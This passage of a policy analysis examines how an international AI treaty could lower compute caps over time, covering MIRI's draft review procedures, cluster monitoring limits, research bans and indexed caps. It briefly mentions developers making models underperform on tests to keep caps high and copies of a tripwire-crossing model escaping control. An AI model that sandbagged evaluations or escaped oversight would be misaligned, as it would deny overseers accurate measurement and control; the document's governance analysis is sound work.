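The MIRI draft allows a much faster initial change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the Council's two members can block approval. If the Director-General cut the cap to 1.5×10^23 FLOP and Washington withheld approval, the cap would return to 10^24 on day 31, and another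 developer could apply to repeat the twelve-day run.

The Chinese inspector could still refuse to sign, because the draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. In practice, the cap for declared runs is whatever both inspectors will accept. But refusing runs one at a time is a poor substitute for a lower cap, because developers wouldn't know the real limit and each refusal could start a new dispute.

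Scher and colleagues defend requiring consensus on the Council as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules. Consensus does protect a permanent cap, but it makes an emergency cut easier to undo, because the higher cap returns if the Council does nothing. The treaty could instead keep the cut in force until both governments agree on a replacement.

*Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, but gives no timetable. The agency would have to cut the limit by a factor of almost 7,000 to get from 10^27 FLOP to 1.5×10^23 FLOP.

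The Frontier and Horizon proposal leaves cuts to the compute thresholds to a neutral international board of experts, who would vote quickly after any discovery that made training more efficient, though it sets no deadline for the vote. Between cuts, the thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. This daily rise makes little sense while algorithms are improving, because a fixed cap already allows more capable models every month.

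Heim and Koessler, writing about regulatory thresholds rather than bans, recommend a review at least every couple of months. The table shows how far the computation needed for a given capability would fall between reviews at the three rates of progress used earlier. The two-week figure for an expert vote is an assumption.

| Procedure | Time | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
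| Expert vote (Frontier and Horizon) | 2 weeks | 1.04-fold | 1.09-fold | 1.17-fold |
| Review advised by Heim and Koessler | 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Miotti's conference | 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
| Review conference in the MIRI draft | 3 years | 27-fold | 1,000-fold | 216,000-fold |

A cap has to last until the next review, so less frequent reviews require deeper cuts. To stay safe for a year, the new cap in the example would have to start at 5×10^22 FLOP if efficiency improves 3× a year, 1.5×10^22 at 10×, and 2.5×10^21 at 60×. With a review every two months, it could start at about 1.2×10^23, 1×10^23 or 7.6×10^22 FLOP at those same rates. A yearly conference could therefore barely keep up if efficiency improves 3× a year, and could not keep up at 60×.

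Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Society may learn to cope with a capability, or defenders may gain more from it than attackers do, which could justify slower cuts for capabilities such as hacking. The same reasoning is weak for the ability to do AI research, because a model that automates research speeds up the progress that makes the cap obsolete.

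A slow review may also come too late to save the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have paused frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The first review conference in the MIRI draft would take place in month 36, after all three of these dates. Gan's dates depend on the example's assumptions, however, and the draft also lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, which would slow the growth in computing power that drives the result.

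### The lowest cap inspectors could enforce

The MIRI draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100 chips operate without monitoring. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about twice as many with 8-bit arithmetic. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6×10^16 FLOP a second.

training time = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per second

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP takes 73 days. The times for smaller clusters assume the same speed per chip.

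| Training computation | 16 H100s | 8 H100s | 1 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 4 years | 32 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 146 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 15 days | 117 days |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a two-year training run as unprecedentedly long and says someone might detect it. If governments cut the cap to 10^23 FLOP but still ignored clusters of 16 chips, they would have only 73 days to detect a run before it reached the cap. To restore the two-year window, they would have to monitor every cluster of two or more H100s. With a cap of 10^22 FLOP, they would have to monitor single chips, including ones much slower than an H100.

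Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall to eight chips, which would lengthen the 73 days only to 146. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably. A limit of one or two chips would also affect many more people, because two H100s cost only about $60,000 in 2025, an eighth of the price of 16.

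Better algorithms create the same problem even if nobody lowers the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms improve 3× a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring must also shrink threefold each year to keep the same control over capabilities. It would fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of computing power under monitoring must either grow over time or be large from the start. Barnett expects control through computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

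Lowering the cap would also require lowering the other thresholds in the MIRI draft. The draft now requires approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, so a cap at that level would leave no range in which training is allowed with approval. To keep a hundredfold range below that cap, governments would have to require approval for every run above 10^20 FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in under two hours. MIRI set the approval threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident.

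A cap that inspectors can't enforce everywhere still has some value. It would bind law-abiding companies, and inspectors could check it in declared facilities, which would hold the vast majority of AI chips. But governments would lose confidence that nobody else was breaking it. One reader of MIRI's forum post argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. If 10^20 FLOP (about 27 hours on one H100) were enough for superintelligence, no government could realistically prevent it, so a plan should not depend on doing so. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the initial cap, but ease of monitoring deserves more weight in later cuts, because each one brings the cap closer to what an unmonitored cluster can do.

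In the example, there isn't much room left to lower the cap. If a cap of 1.5×10^23 FLOP fell as fast as algorithms improved, it would reach 10^23 in about four months at 3× a year, two months at 10×, or five weeks at 60×. It would reach 10^22 in two and a half years, 14 months or eight months, respectively.

### Slowing the progress that erodes the cap

If governments cannot keep lowering the cap, they can try to slow algorithmic progress instead. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

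The MIRI draft controls licensed runs mainly through a list of approved techniques. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the agreement, so a newer method in a developer's code would be evidence of illegal research. The draft counts the selection and generation of training data as methods, which matters because better data may explain much of recent progress.

A separate article restricts research. It covers better training methods, ways to train outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. A division of the CTB would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, which means allowed under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

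Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The CTB could also exempt such projects from the cap or presume approval for them in the licensed band. *Keep the Future Human* would exempt some systems from its strictest liability rules. The exempt systems include "narrow" ones with a small, fixed set of tasks, "weak" ones below expert level, and "passive" ones that can do little without direct human involvement.

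These exemptions become more valuable as the cap falls, because a lower cap prohibits more harmless projects. But a method developed for one task can turn out to work for many others. Researchers first built the transformer for machine translation, and it later became the basis of modern language models. So inspectors would have to examine an exempt project's method as well as its purpose.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally estimates that a legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce a gain of 10× a year to about 1.26×, and a tenfold safety margin would last ten years instead of one. A yearly conference would then be adequate. Progress might slow less if the researchers who lost their funding were the least productive.

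Scher and colleagues also want to prevent sudden advances, which a review of the cap could catch only after they happened. They point out that current models need far more data to learn than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also worry that some approaches other than deep learning might need too little computation for any FLOP cap to restrict them.

### Objections to restricting research

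A ban on publishing and teaching part of computer science seriously limits scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that this ban could be narrow and has precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to run certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

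The legal precedents for making research automatically secret are weaker than they look. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates free speech. AI methods are also already common knowledge in many companies. Governments could pay affected researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center has done for former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. That would protect their incomes but would not replace the lost research.

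Verification is harder. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

The reply is that ideas from small experiments still have to work in large runs, and many do not. Testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, resident auditors and automated code review. Rewarding informants, another of the 28, has a strong precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Some of the other methods, such as lie detectors, are not yet reliable enough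 to use.

Scher's list also includes testing models for unexplained capability gains. The crossing in the example could be one. Either the approved methods could already automate AI research at 3×10^23 FLOP, in which case the cap was too high from the start, or the developer used a method that was not approved. Inspectors should find out which before they decide how far to cut the cap, because a hidden method calls for an investigation as well as a lower cap.

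The most serious objection is that AI systems may do AI research themselves. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and would be much harder for inspectors to detect than human researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that algorithmic research may be among the first intellectual work AI automates, which could make progress faster than it is today.

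Scher replies that constant surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a person. Inspectors could examine what the system produces, or restrict chips to approved models. These measures work where inspectors control the chips, but the checkpoint in the example can run on two H100s, far below the monitoring limit. A research ban would protect the cap most before a model crosses this tripwire, and much less if copies of that model escaped afterwards.

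### Starting well below the frontier

A low initial cap reduces the need for fast revisions. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty begins, and better algorithms cut that requirement tenfold each year. With a cap of 10^27, developers could legally reach the capability on the first day. With a cap of 10^24, governments would have a year to agree on a cut, and with a cap of 10^23 they would have two.

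Starting with a lower cap does not postpone the day when the capability needs too little computation for enforcement to work. In this example, the requirement falls to 10^23 FLOP after two years whatever the initial cap. Until then, however, a lower cap offers protection if slow conferences or vetoes delay or block a reduction. This is a strong argument for it because the revision procedures are so weak.

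MIRI also urges caution because existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

However, a low cap could mean giving up large benefits. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI development to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold below the frontier is the most likely to catch models that later prove harmless. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so a cap at that level would stop many university groups and small firms from doing larger runs.

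The MIRI draft reduces this loss by letting people keep using existing models, including those trained above the cap. People would therefore mainly lose future improvements, and exemptions for medicine and other applications would preserve some of those. The case for a wide margin is strongest if the exemptions work and governments fear a catastrophe.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP may still be hard to sell politically. Another reader of MIRI's post noted that it is far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, so officials may consider it extreme. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety, and agreed that political feasibility had probably shaped the existing thresholds. MIRI's proposal is also stricter because it would ban training above the cap, while those laws impose duties on training above their thresholds.

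### Tying the cap to measured efficiency

An indexed cap would fall automatically as training became more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds, all as fixed numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to an index by proposing to revise the limit when a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. Under their plan, an expert panel would meet regularly and have the power to act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice of tests to further research.

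A simple version of the rule could be:

new cap = old cap × (computation used by the new model ÷ computation used by the earlier model with the same score)

A cap indexed to gains in training efficiency could fall sharply. The newer of Alibaba's two Qwen models needed about a tenth of the computation, so a cap tied to that pair would have dropped from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a single step. Other pairs would give very different results, so people who disagree about the rate of progress would also disagree about the cap. After one year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3×10^23 if the index showed a gain of 3×, but to 1.7×10^22 if it showed 60×.

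Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute, the measure an index would depend on. Researchers don't agree on which performance test to use or when to apply it, and outsiders may need confidential information to check the result. Developers could also make a model do badly on the chosen tests to keep the cap high. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that companies with money at stake would similarly try to satisfy any condition for raising the cap, whether or not AI had become safer.

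Heim and Koessler mention a simpler automatic rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the computation used for the largest model. This suits a regulator that wants to follow the frontier, but it would not work for a treaty cap, because the largest model would probably predate the treaty and the threshold would never fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that should rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. This keeps regulation manageable, but a treaty cap that rose in the same way would permit more dangerous models each year.

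An index would be more reliable if the limits on research worked. MIRI notes that scaling laws could support fairly solid predictions once algorithms and data stopped improving. The CTB could then test licensed models for any remaining progress and make small corrections. While methods are still changing quickly, an index would always be late, because it would change only after someone had trained a more efficient model.

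Until better measurements exist, a fixed schedule of cuts would be safer than a formula. Governments could agree in advance to lower the cap by about a third every two months, which matches progress of 10× a year, and let an expert panel slow the schedule if tests showed less progress. If the panel or the governments failed to agree, the cap would keep falling. The schedule would have to end once the cap became too low for inspectors to enforce.
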